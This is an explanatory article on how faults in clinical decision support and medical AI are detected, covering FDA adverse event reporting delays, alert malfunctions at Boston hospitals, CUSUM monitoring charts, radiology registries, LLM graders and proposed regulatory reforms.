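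| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, announced in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports are known to be late, which is 16% of those with usable dates.

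Manufacturers were late in filing 1,004 reports of deaths (7% of all death reports) and 198,051 reports of injuries (13%). Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about devices in the highest-risk class were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

Three companies filed more than half of the late reports, and Becton Dickinson alone filed a quarter. AHCJ, an association of health journalists, published the company's explanation in *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Becton Dickinson said it reviewed 2 million service records after an inspection in March 2020 and reported the events it found, so it had not been holding back customer complaints. If so, the company had the information for up to two years without recognizing it as a sign of danger. That would be more a failure to notice than a failure to report, but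 the FDA still learned of the events late.

Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. Schneider reported that one glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, and that all of its late reports reached the FDA in the month its maker issued a recall. Before then, anyone watching the database would have seen a steady flow of on-time reports but badly underestimated the total number.

The study covers all kinds of devices, so it doesn't show how punctually makers of AI devices report events. It also relies on manufacturers' own statements about when they learned of an event, and it measures delays only from then. This leaves out the time a doctor took to suspect the device and tell the company.

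### Alerts that failed at a Boston hospital

Some faults last for years because nobody reports them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faulty reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The reminders followed fixed rules in a records system the hospital had built, so the study is best read as a historical baseline for software much simpler than today's predictive models.

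One reminder concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can make the thyroid underactive. The software suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder's rule.

The effect was almost invisible. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their doctors still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but none would have been due a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

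In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and chose this reminder as an example. It failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The fault had gone unnoticed for 39 months, and staff fixed the rule the next day. The researchers estimated that 9,774 reminders had failed to appear. Fewer patients were affected, because the same reminder can appear several times for one patient.

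The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. They saw that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, although the state requires regular lead testing of children. Someone had added conditions for sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left the values empty, so no child could meet them. The system failed to show about 177,000 reminders over 850 days.

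Somebody had later removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened. Without the graphs, probably nobody would have found this fault.

The other two faults produced too many reminders, and users complained almost at once. In one case, a software upgrade caused about 860,000 unwanted reminders, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram. The hospital fixed the problem within a few days. In the other, a reminder began recommending drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were already taking them. Staff took 19 days to trace the fault to a separate drug classification service and fix it.

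A later study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* by Wright, Ai and colleagues, found the same contrast at other hospitals. It collected 68 faults from 14 US sites. Users discovered 37 of them and were much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. At one hospital, an outside service that advised on scan orders stopped getting through for four days. Its alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, and nobody complained. The hospital found out from a program that counted the alerts.

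#### What hospital leaders knew

The 2016 study also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. Twenty-four had learned of a malfunction from users' reports, but only six had found one by reviewing data on how the alerts performed. Eighteen had little or no confidence that they could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents answered an email to a professional mailing list, so these figures may not apply to hospitals in general.

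Users at Brigham often knew about the faults while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not, which surprised the researchers. Clinicians there still notice problems as they work. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews with 15 of them, one clinician who often disagreed with the sepsis flag said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

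*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) reports that similar faults tend to recur across organisations. Counting alerts also won't reveal some failures of predictive models. For example, a sepsis model can raise the usual number of alarms each day while a growing share of them are for the wrong patients.

### How many reports it takes

A calculation with invented figures shows why waiting for reports can be slow. A system gives 10,000 recommendations a month, and 1% of them, or 100, are unsafe. Clinicians notice 30 of those and report 5% of the ones they notice, which makes 1.5 reports a month. Half of the reports name the software, which leaves 0.75 usable reports a month.

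At 0.75 usable reports a month, an analyst who needs five to recognise a pattern will wait 6.7 months on average. In that time the system will issue about 670 unsafe recommendations. If the reports arrive at random, there is about a one in ten chance that the wait will exceed ten and a half months.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45% of health professionals had encountered a harmful event involving a device and 17% had ever reported one. A reporting rate as low as 5% would be compatible with those figures. When someone asked the MHRA for records from January 2020 onwards, it found fewer than five reports from professionals about symptom-checker apps of any brand, even though Babylon said people had used its chatbot millions of times.

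The next table changes one factor at a time:

| Change | Usable reports a month | Months until five reports | Unsafe recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.75 | 6.7 | 667 |
| Clinicians notice 60%, not 30% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 333 |
| Clinicians report 10%, not 5% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 333 |
| Every report names the software | 1.5 | 3.3 | 333 |
| One report is enough | 0.75 | 1.3 | 133 |
| Hospitals use the system twice as much | 1.5 | 3.3 | 667 |
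| 0.1% of advice is unsafe, not 1% | 0.075 | 67 | 667 |

The shares of errors that clinicians notice, report and attribute to the software multiply together, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. In this example, reporting matters most because it has the most room to improve. The share of errors reported could in theory rise twentyfold, while the share noticed can only a little more than triple and the share of reports that name the software can only double. Clinicians won't report every error, but raising the reporting rate from 5% to 20% would produce the five reports in under two months, after 167 unsafe recommendations.

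Acting on the first report would help even more, but a hospital would need more staff to investigate every first report, and many turn out to be about an unlucky patient or a colleague's mistake.

As the bottom two rows show, the number of unsafe recommendations issued before the fifth report is the same regardless of how busy the system is or how often it errs. It equals the number of reports needed divided by the share of errors that lead to a usable report, or 5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 667. A rarer fault therefore takes longer to find, but it reaches just as many patients before it is found.

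The calculation also assumes that all five reports reach the same analyst. If ten hospitals split the 10,000 recommendations equally and did not share their reports, each would wait more than five years on average for its fifth report. By then the hospitals together would have received about 6,700 unsafe recommendations.

### Which faults come to light quickly

Sudden faults that produce obviously wrong advice are discovered fastest, because many people see them on the same day and can remember how the software behaved the day before. The Boston cases suggest that users complain within hours or days, and that most of the delay after that is technical work. But a sudden fault that makes alerts disappear can last for years unless someone counts the alerts or reviews a random sample of what the software does.

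A single case can reveal a rare, severe error, such as Watson's advice for the bleeding patient, if a clinician recognises the danger. Suppose the invented system makes one such error in every 10,000 recommendations, or one a month. With the same rates of noticing, reporting and naming the software, the first usable report would take 11 years on average. If the error is so shocking that clinicians notice 80% of cases, report half of those and name the software in half of their reports, it would take five months. Five patients would still have received the advice by then.

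When an AI's accuracy declines gradually, no single event prompts a complaint. Suppose a hospital treats 50 sepsis patients a month and its alarm catches 60% of them, but that figure drops by one percentage point every month. Each month the alarm misses half a patient more than the month before, which no nurse could notice. Over a year, it misses 39 more patients than it would have at its original accuracy. Complaints are unlikely to reveal this decline, and Babic and colleagues doubt that device reports would either. Independent studies can find it, but they are slow to appear.

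Harm concentrated in one group may take longest to detect, because good results for everyone else hide it. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of sepsis patients who are not on dialysis but only 30% of those who are. If dialysis patients make up 5% of the total, the alarm catches 58.5% overall, and a hospital that checked only that figure would see almost nothing wrong. Yet among 1,000 sepsis patients, the alarm would miss 35 of the 50 on dialysis, compared with 20 if it worked as well for them as for everyone else. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was already doing so in 2013, six years before the study that exposed it.

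### How quickly is quickly enough

To judge whether a correction came soon enough, it is better to count the patients whose care the fault could have changed before then than to count days or alerts. The thyroid reminder failed for 39 months and the fault from the Boston software upgrade lasted only a few days, but the upgrade produced nearly 90 times as many faulty reminders as the thyroid fault suppressed. Counting alerts can also mislead, because some are so obviously wrong that no doctor would follow them, such as a reminder to order a mammogram for a baby boy.

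For Practice Fusion, the count of 230 million alerts is therefore less useful than the number of care plans that resulted. Laine and Doctor (2020) wrote that doctors started more than 700,000 pain care plans because of the alert in 2016 and 2017, and that 20% to 33% of the plans involved opioids. That would be roughly 140,000 to 230,000 opioid plans, although some of those patients would have received opioids anyway.

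The number of patients who can acceptably be exposed to unsafe advice depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose the advice reaches 100 patients a month and seriously harms one in 50 of them. A hospital that wants to correct the fault before it expects one serious injury has 15 days. If the advice seriously harms one in 5,000, the hospital has more than four years. Waiting seven months for five reports would be far too slow for the more dangerous fault but adequate for the milder one. Choosing one expected injury as the limit is a moral judgement, and a hospital might reasonably choose a lower limit.

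Wider use can also make the delay after detection more damaging than the delay before it. If 100 hospitals each used the invented system as heavily as in the first example, and all their reports went to the vendor, the fifth report would arrive in about two days, after the same 667 unsafe recommendations. But the system would now be issuing 10,000 unsafe recommendations a month. If the manufacturer left the software running and took the full 30 days to tell the FDA, the total would rise by about 10,000. If it took six months, the total would rise by 60,000.

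European law allows less time. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, manufacturers must report a serious threat to public health within two days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health within 10 days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. In the example, a 15-day limit would prevent about 5,000 more unsafe recommendations than a 30-day limit, provided that someone acted on the report as soon as it arrived. For a small tool in a single hospital, getting more reports helps most, but for software in hundreds of hospitals, how fast the vendor acts on the first few reports matters more.

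## Continuous monitoring of performance in hospitals

Wright and colleagues discovered the broken lead-testing reminder in Boston only by graphing how often each alert fired. Continuous monitoring makes this kind of check routine. A computer tracks what the software receives, what it recommends and what happens to the patients, and warns staff when the figures change. This can catch a fault that begins after a one-off evaluation has ended, even if nobody complains. The main weakness is that the quickest signals show only that something has changed, while the outcomes that would show whether the advice was wrong can take months to arrive.

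### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing results, wrong units, new scanners, a different mix of patients | Bad advice based on normal-looking inputs |
| Number of alerts | Alerts that stop or suddenly multiply | A steady number of alerts for the wrong patients |
| Clinicians' overrides | Advice that clinicians reject | Errors that clinicians accept |
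| Agreement with later outcomes | Falling accuracy | Recent errors, because the outcomes aren't in yet |
| Results by patient group | Harm that the overall figure hides | Faults in groups too small to measure |

The simplest check is to count how often a program runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly counts for two of them dropped to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped because staff changed the text label that the system used to select scans for it. A change to the hospital's technical systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Before the monitoring began in earnest in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

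Another fault made an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck fail repeatedly, but staff reported the failures one at a time and each looked different. An annual review used records of the inputs to compare the scans that had worked with those that hadn't. It found that the algorithm couldn't handle the large images and thin slices that a new type of CT scanner often produced. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to finish a case without the AI's outline and 19 minutes with it. All three faults left staff with no output, which is much easier to detect than a plausible but wrong recommendation.

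Statistical programs can also find subtler faults by looking for unusual patterns in the counts. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of six such programs on Boston alerts with known faults. Five of the six detected the faults in the lead-testing reminder and in a vaccine reminder. Only the sixth detected the fault in the thyroid reminder, probably because those reminders had slowly become less frequent instead of stopping. A hospital that relied on one method could miss a whole type of fault.

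The extra work needn't be large. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues) examined five years of data on 226 alerts and found 21 suspicious changes in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert running for one month). At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would investigate about one suspicious change every two months.

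*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends looking for clusters of overrides, in which clinicians reject the AI's advice, along with changes in alert rates, processing times and near-miss reports. A cluster is more informative than a single override, which may be the clinician's mistake. But a low override rate doesn't show that the advice is good, particularly at a hospital where nurses think they need a doctor's permission to override it.

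Rising agreement with the software can be a warning sign. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a monitoring platform on old chest X-rays from two NHS hospital groups (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). Four readers at each site accepted or rejected an AI tool's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was steady at one site but rose from about 70% to 83% at the other, according to the fitted model. The readers there may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped checking it carefully. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no correct answers to compare with. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

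### Changed patients and changed meanings

Drift can change the mix of patients a model is used on, P(x), or the chance that a patient with given inputs has the disease, P(y|x). Here x is the information the model receives about a patient, and y is whether the patient has the disease.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 20% of patients with a fever and a fast pulse have sepsis. A nearby emergency department closes, and twice as many patients with these signs arrive. The distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed and the model raises more alarms, but its estimate of 20% is still right. Now suppose instead that a mild virus replaces a bacterial infection as the usual cause of these signs, so that only 5% of the patients have sepsis. The model's inputs are the same, so it still estimates 20%. A monitor that tracked only inputs and alerts would show nothing unusual, even though the model's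 estimate is now four times the actual risk.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* also lists changes to the outcome a model is meant to predict. For example, a hospital might adopt a new definition of sepsis, which would immediately change a sepsis model's measured accuracy without changing any patient's care.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for worse performance. This seems right, because a change in the inputs may be harmless, and retraining the model after every such change could make things worse. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that too much retraining can destabilise a model, while too little lets its performance decline.

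A steady AUC doesn't rule out drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one of them, alerts and false alarms increased over the years, although the AUC and the number of patients with each disease stayed similar. The increase was probably due to staff recording more observations about each patient. If all scores rise together, the ranking of patients and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more patients cross the alarm threshold.

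### The cumulative sum chart

When a hospital can label the AI's output in each case as right or wrong, it has to decide how many errors are too many. Checking the error rate once a month is slow, and a few unlucky cases can distort the rate. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead updates a running total after every case and raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

Suppose a hospital considers an error rate of 10% acceptable and 20% unacceptable. Each case changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely that result would be at the unacceptable rate:

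- An error adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, because it is twice as likely at 20% as at 10%.
- A correct result adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, because it is slightly less likely.

If the total would fall below zero, the chart resets it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + change)

Without this floor, a long run of correct results would push the total far below zero, and the total would have to climb all the way back before a new fault could trigger an alarm.

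If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3, five errors within eight cases are enough to trigger it from a starting total of zero (5 × 0.693 − 3 × 0.118 = 3.11). At the acceptable error rate, the total tends to fall by 0.037 per case, so it usually stays near zero. At a true error rate of 20%, it rises by an average of 0.044 per case (0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118). Dividing 3 by 0.044 gives a rough estimate of 70 cases before an alarm. The average wait is shorter, at about 53 cases, when the calculation includes the floor, which stops some correct results from lowering the total.

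A lower alarm level detects a fault sooner but produces more false alarms. The approximate averages are:

| Alarm level | Cases until an alarm at a 20% error rate | Cases between false alarms at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 180 |
| 3 | 53 | 630 |
| 5 | Just under 100 | 5,000 |

If the hospital labels 20 cases a week, an alarm level of 3 would detect the fault in less than three weeks and give a false alarm about every seven months. A level of 5 would take about five weeks, with a false alarm roughly every five years. The lower level makes sense for a tool whose errors can kill, as long as somebody has time to investigate. But a hospital with 30 charts set to 3 would get about one false alarm a week, and staff might start to ignore them, as they do with bad sepsis alerts.

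Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 15%, a chart set to 3 needs an average of about 120 cases to detect the rise.

#### Adjusting for the patient

Luis and colleagues used a version of the chart that adjusts for differences between patients. They tracked how often two commercial X-ray tools reported each abnormality, without checking whether the reports were correct. A formula based on each patient's age and sex gave the expected probability, p, that the tool would report the abnormality. To test whether the odds of a report had doubled, the chart added ln(2/(1 + p)) if the tool reported the abnormality and ln(1/(1 + p)) if it didn't.

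A report adds 0.644 if p is 5%, but only 0.288 if p is 50%. A report of a hardened aorta therefore counts for more in a young patient than in an old one. A hospital that admits more elderly patients shouldn't get an alarm just because the tool finds more age-related diseases. However, the adjustment works only for characteristics in the formula, which here included only age and sex.

The researchers set the alarm levels by simulating a stable tool 5,000 times and choosing the level that gave a false alarm in about 5% of runs. Four findings triggered alarms among 898 X-rays at one site. Some or all of these alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers ran separate charts for each finding, each tool and each direction of change. Eighty charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four false alarms on average.

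They had no such results for the second site, because the platform had deleted its raw data after 30 days. A hospital with the same retention setting would lose much of the evidence about any fault that took longer than a month to find.

### Late outcomes and treated patients

A chart of errors can't raise an alarm until staff learn which results were wrong. Suppose a tool handles 30 cases a week, and its error rate jumps to 20%. If staff knew at once which results were wrong, a chart set to 3 would raise an alarm after about 12 days and 11 errors, on average. If they had to wait 30 days to learn each patient's outcome, the alarm would come after about six weeks and 36 errors. For a score that predicts heart disease over ten years, outcomes would come too late for the alarm to be useful.

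A correct warning can look false if doctors act on it and the treatment works. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in half of those 40, so only 20 deteriorate. The alarm's positive predictive value was 40%, but the hospital would calculate 20% from its records. More effective treatment would make the alarm look even less accurate. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model would underestimate such patients' risk without treatment and might stop flagging them.

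Treatment can change the outcomes used to check a model's predictions. Monitoring only untreated patients avoids this, but they are mostly patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and who goes untreated changes as clinicians gain or lose trust in the model. An ordinary chart can therefore give too many false alarms. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a cumulative sum chart whose alarm level changes over time, and used it to look for worsening calibration in a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

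Any method that relies on untreated patients needs them to resemble treated patients with the same recorded information, or at least to differ from them in a constant way. This may not be true. If doctors treat patients whose skin is grey and clammy, and nobody records this, the untreated patients will be healthier than their records suggest. The model will then seem to overestimate risk even if it is accurate. Feng and colleagues also simulated how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse. If doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to check its predictions against.

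A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding a random share of the warnings and comparing the outcomes. Few doctors would agree to this for a disease as dangerous as sepsis, though it might be acceptable for a reminder about a routine test.

Hospitals can also look for doubtful results without waiting for outcomes. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a system they developed to monitor software that detects brain bleeds. Five other models read the same scan, and the radiologist sees how many agree with the main one. In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about disagreement improved accuracy when the main model had reported a bleed. When it had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

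This method relies on the models making different mistakes. If all six miss the same faint bleed, the radiologist sees complete agreement. Fang and colleagues found that their system's errors tended to involve very subtle bleeds and other scans that radiologists also find hard, where help would be most useful. Each new use also needs its own set of labelled scans for training.

### Radiology's shared registry

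In radiology, AI software can be checked against radiologists' reports instead of patient outcomes, because a radiologist normally writes a report on every scan soon after the software has analysed it. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, based a registry called Assess-AI on these reports. According to the ACR, by 2026 the registry covered 12 uses of imaging AI, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks.

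Hospitals send the registry the AI's results, the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, and information about the scans and patients. A language model checks whether each report mentions, for example, a brain bleed. The registry calculates how often the AI and the reports agree, and compares the hospital with others across the country. Staff can look up the cases where the two disagree and examine the original scans.

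Continuous monitoring can help a hospital locate the cause of a problem. In *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), two of whom work for the ACR, give the hypothetical example of a scanner upgrade that lowers agreement, which staff could trace by sorting the results by scanner and software version. They also point out that at many hospitals a disease is less common among patients than it was in the tests behind the software's FDA clearance. This can greatly reduce the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. A tool that correctly flags 90% of patients with the disease and clears 90% of those without it would have a positive predictive value of 90% if half the patients had the disease, but only 32% if 5% did. A hospital could mistake this drop for a fault when the software is working as designed.

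Agreement with the radiologist's report is weaker evidence that the AI is correct than agreement with the patient's outcome. If the radiologist saw the AI's result and trusted it too much, both may be wrong, and the registry will record the case as a success. Reviewing only disagreements won't reveal such errors, so hospitals should also check a random sample of cases where the two agree.

The language model can also misread reports, which is why the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth". Flanders (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language-model agents to look for brain bleeds in the reports on 29,766 head scans, and the best AUC was only 0.78. That study used its own models and instructions, so the registry may do better.

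Even when the language model reads most reports correctly, its errors make the AI tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, the language model reads 95% of reports correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). If the tool's accuracy fell to 90%, agreement would fall to 86%. The drop is still visible, so the registry is more useful for detecting a change in a tool's accuracy than for measuring the accuracy itself.

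### Checking a sample of written answers

Hospitals can't judge a language model's record summaries or draft advice simply by looking at what later happens to the patient. Someone has to compare the text with the patient's record. Hospitals can't do this for every answer, but they can check a random sample.

If 1% of a tool's outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). That is the chance of discovering the problem only if the reviewers never miss an unsafe output. If they catch a share s of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01s)²⁰⁰:

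| Unsafe outputs that reviewers catch | Chance of finding at least one in 200 | Outputs needed for an 87% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 200 |
| 60% | 70% | About 330 |
| 25% | 39% | About 800 |

The last row is plausible, since in the simulations of AI-drafted replies that Raj Ratwani described, 75% of doctors missed the error. Reviewers who are looking for errors should do better than busy doctors answering messages, but a hospital can't assume they catch every error. It could test them by slipping known errors into the sample.

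If reviewers who catch every error find no unsafe recommendations in a sample of 200, the true unsafe rate could still be up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, the limit rises to about 6%.

Sampling a tool's outputs requires a complete list of them. Duke Health has one for Scout, a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that the hospital logs each request with the user, the patient, the answer and its citations. Investigators can use the log to see what the tool wrote and to count the total number of answers, which they need to calculate an error rate.

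*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests organising checks on the models by task, such as summarising or translating, and combining automated measures with human review. A hospital with ten products that summarise records could then save work by using the same tests for each.

#### Software that grades software

Human review is slower than AI grading. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested an AI grader on summaries of patients' records. People took an average of 600 seconds to evaluate a summary, and the grader took 22. The grader's scores were also close to the experts', with an agreement statistic of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also found that a grader's ratings of answers to patients' questions about surgery were close to doctors' ratings.

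A grader can have high average agreement with doctors and still miss unsafe output. If doctors rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe and a grader passes all 100, the grader agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every unsafe note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of children's decision support in which graders agreed with doctors on a graded safety scale. When the researchers asked the same kind of grader for a pass or fail instead, it passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

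Graders seem to be particularly bad at detecting what an AI has left out. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight grader designs did only slightly better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed, though they were good at detecting added or changed facts. A note that omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns could therefore get a good score. The graders' detection of omissions partly recovered when they checked the facts in the conversation against the note one at a time.

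Checking more notes, or checking them faster, won't help a grader that never detects omissions, because it will miss every answer that is unsafe for that reason. By contrast, if 100 answers in a batch of 10,000 were unsafe, a grader that caught a random 10% of unsafe answers would find about ten of them.

The grader's instructions also affect its results. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, changing only these instructions raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that rewrote its instructions halfway through the year could easily mistake the result for a sharp drop in the scribe's quality. Graders may also be biased towards AI-written text. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, models from three families all preferred AI-written replies to patients over clinicians' drafts.

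Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep reviewing random outputs, including those that the grader has passed, without seeing its verdict. They propose tracking how often the clinicians and the grader disagree on a cumulative sum chart. An alarm could mean that the clinical tool, the grader or the mix of patients has changed. To help tell these apart, the hospital can regularly run the grader on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. If its verdicts change, the grader has changed. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how well it works in a hospital. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI graders, 13 lacked even basic validation by human experts.

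### Who can afford to monitor

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care to check whether each AI system is running properly, remains accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. For every measure, the monitoring plan names a person responsible for acting on a change and specifies what they should do. This matters because an alarm doesn't protect patients unless someone is responsible for responding to it. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a challenge for health systems with fewer resources.

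The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit, describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. It says most health systems don't have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Many hospitals seem to do less than comprehensive monitoring. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that ten interviewees weren't monitoring AI at all, many because their projects were still at an early stage. Vendors don't necessarily monitor their tools either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

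Joining a registry is much cheaper than building a monitoring system. Assess-AI's listed fees range from $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations to $12,500 for the largest practices, plus a one-time $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. The fees don't include the staff time needed to connect the hospital's systems and investigate disagreements, which is probably the larger cost for a small hospital.

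Some hospitals have too few relevant patients to monitor performance quickly, and more money can't fix that. A hospital with one relevant case a week would need about a year to collect the 53 cases that a chart set to 3 requires on average. Large hospitals have the same problem with small groups of patients. If a hospital treats 50 sepsis patients a month and 5% of them are on dialysis, a separate chart for dialysis patients would need about 21 months.

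Twenty hospitals with one case a week each could collect the same 53 cases in less than three weeks by pooling their data. Pooling works well if the fault is in the vendor's software and affects every hospital. If the fault comes from one hospital's scanner or laboratory feed, the other 19 hospitals' good results would hide it. A small hospital that joins a shared registry should still keep its own count of how often each tool runs. This takes little expertise and would reveal within days that a tool has stopped working.

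## Reforms and the evidence for them

A hospital doesn't need anyone's permission to count how often its own software runs, but it can't make a vendor admit that the same tool failed elsewhere or make the FDA collect more useful reports. Researchers, hospitals and regulators have proposed reforms that would do these things, but the amount of evidence for them varies widely.

The table gives the best evidence for each reform. "Measured effect" means someone tried the reform and recorded the results. "Inference" means a known failure shows what was missing, so supplying it would probably have helped. "Argument" means the reform is supported by reasoning alone.

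| Reform | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better report fields | Reports that don't show whether AI was involved | Inference |
| Usage counts | Report totals that give no error rate | Inference |
| Quarterly reports on changed conditions | Models used on patients or data they weren't built for | Argument |
| Independent investigation | Manufacturers judging their own products | Inference |
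| A channel for non-device software | Faults that nobody has to report | Inference |
| Required monitoring | Faults that users don't notice | Measured effect for monitoring, argument for requiring it |
| Retained logs | Incidents that nobody can reconstruct | Inference |
| Public model information | Buyers who don't know how a model was tested | Argument |
| Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after | Tests that can't cover everything generative AI might do | Argument |
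| Shorter reporting deadlines | Regulators who hear about harm late | Inference |

No published study seems to have compared how long unsafe advice went undetected before and after any of these changes.

### What a report should contain

Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI devices and couldn't tell in 35% of them whether the AI might have contributed to the reported problem. A better form would ask for the product, the software version, where it was running and what the AI did. An analyst could then see, for example, that five missed strokes all followed the same update.

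The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests two further fields. One would record a mismatch between the model's training data and the patients it is now used on. The other would cover algorithmic stability, which Babic and colleagues define as giving similar results for similar patients.

A nurse reporting a bad alert can't know any of this, and probably doesn't know the version number either. People may also leave a new field blank. The FDA's form already has a field for the location of the event, and it contained no information in any of the 943 AI reports that Babic and colleagues examined. It would be better for the software to attach its own name, version and site to the report, so the nurse only has to describe what happened. This should be fairly easy for an alert built into the records system, but much harder for a note that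 a doctor wrote with a separate chat tool and pasted in.

Usage counts would help show whether a rise in problem reports reflects wider use of a device. Reports of problems with the TruDi surgical navigation system rose sharply after its maker added AI. If the maker had been required to disclose how many operations used each version, the FDA could have checked whether reports per operation had also risen. Companies may object that sales figures are confidential, but they could publish a range, such as 10,000 to 50,000 uses a year. A range would reveal less to competitors and still rule out some explanations for a rise in reports.

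Even an exact count of reports wouldn't show how often a product gives unsafe advice. Suppose two products each give unsafe advice once in 1,000 uses, but clinicians report 5% of the errors from one and 0.5% from the other. After a million uses of each, the FDA would have 50 reports about the first and five about the second, and the product whose users reported errors more diligently would look ten times as dangerous.

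### Reports on changed conditions

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers give the FDA a report every three months on any substantial change in a model's training data or in the conditions in which hospitals use it. Their examples include a triage tool that a developer tests on general patients and a hospital then uses to manage the queue for intensive care, and a tool that moves from New York to California, where the most common chronic diseases are different. The current system does not cover these changes because they are neither injuries nor malfunctions.

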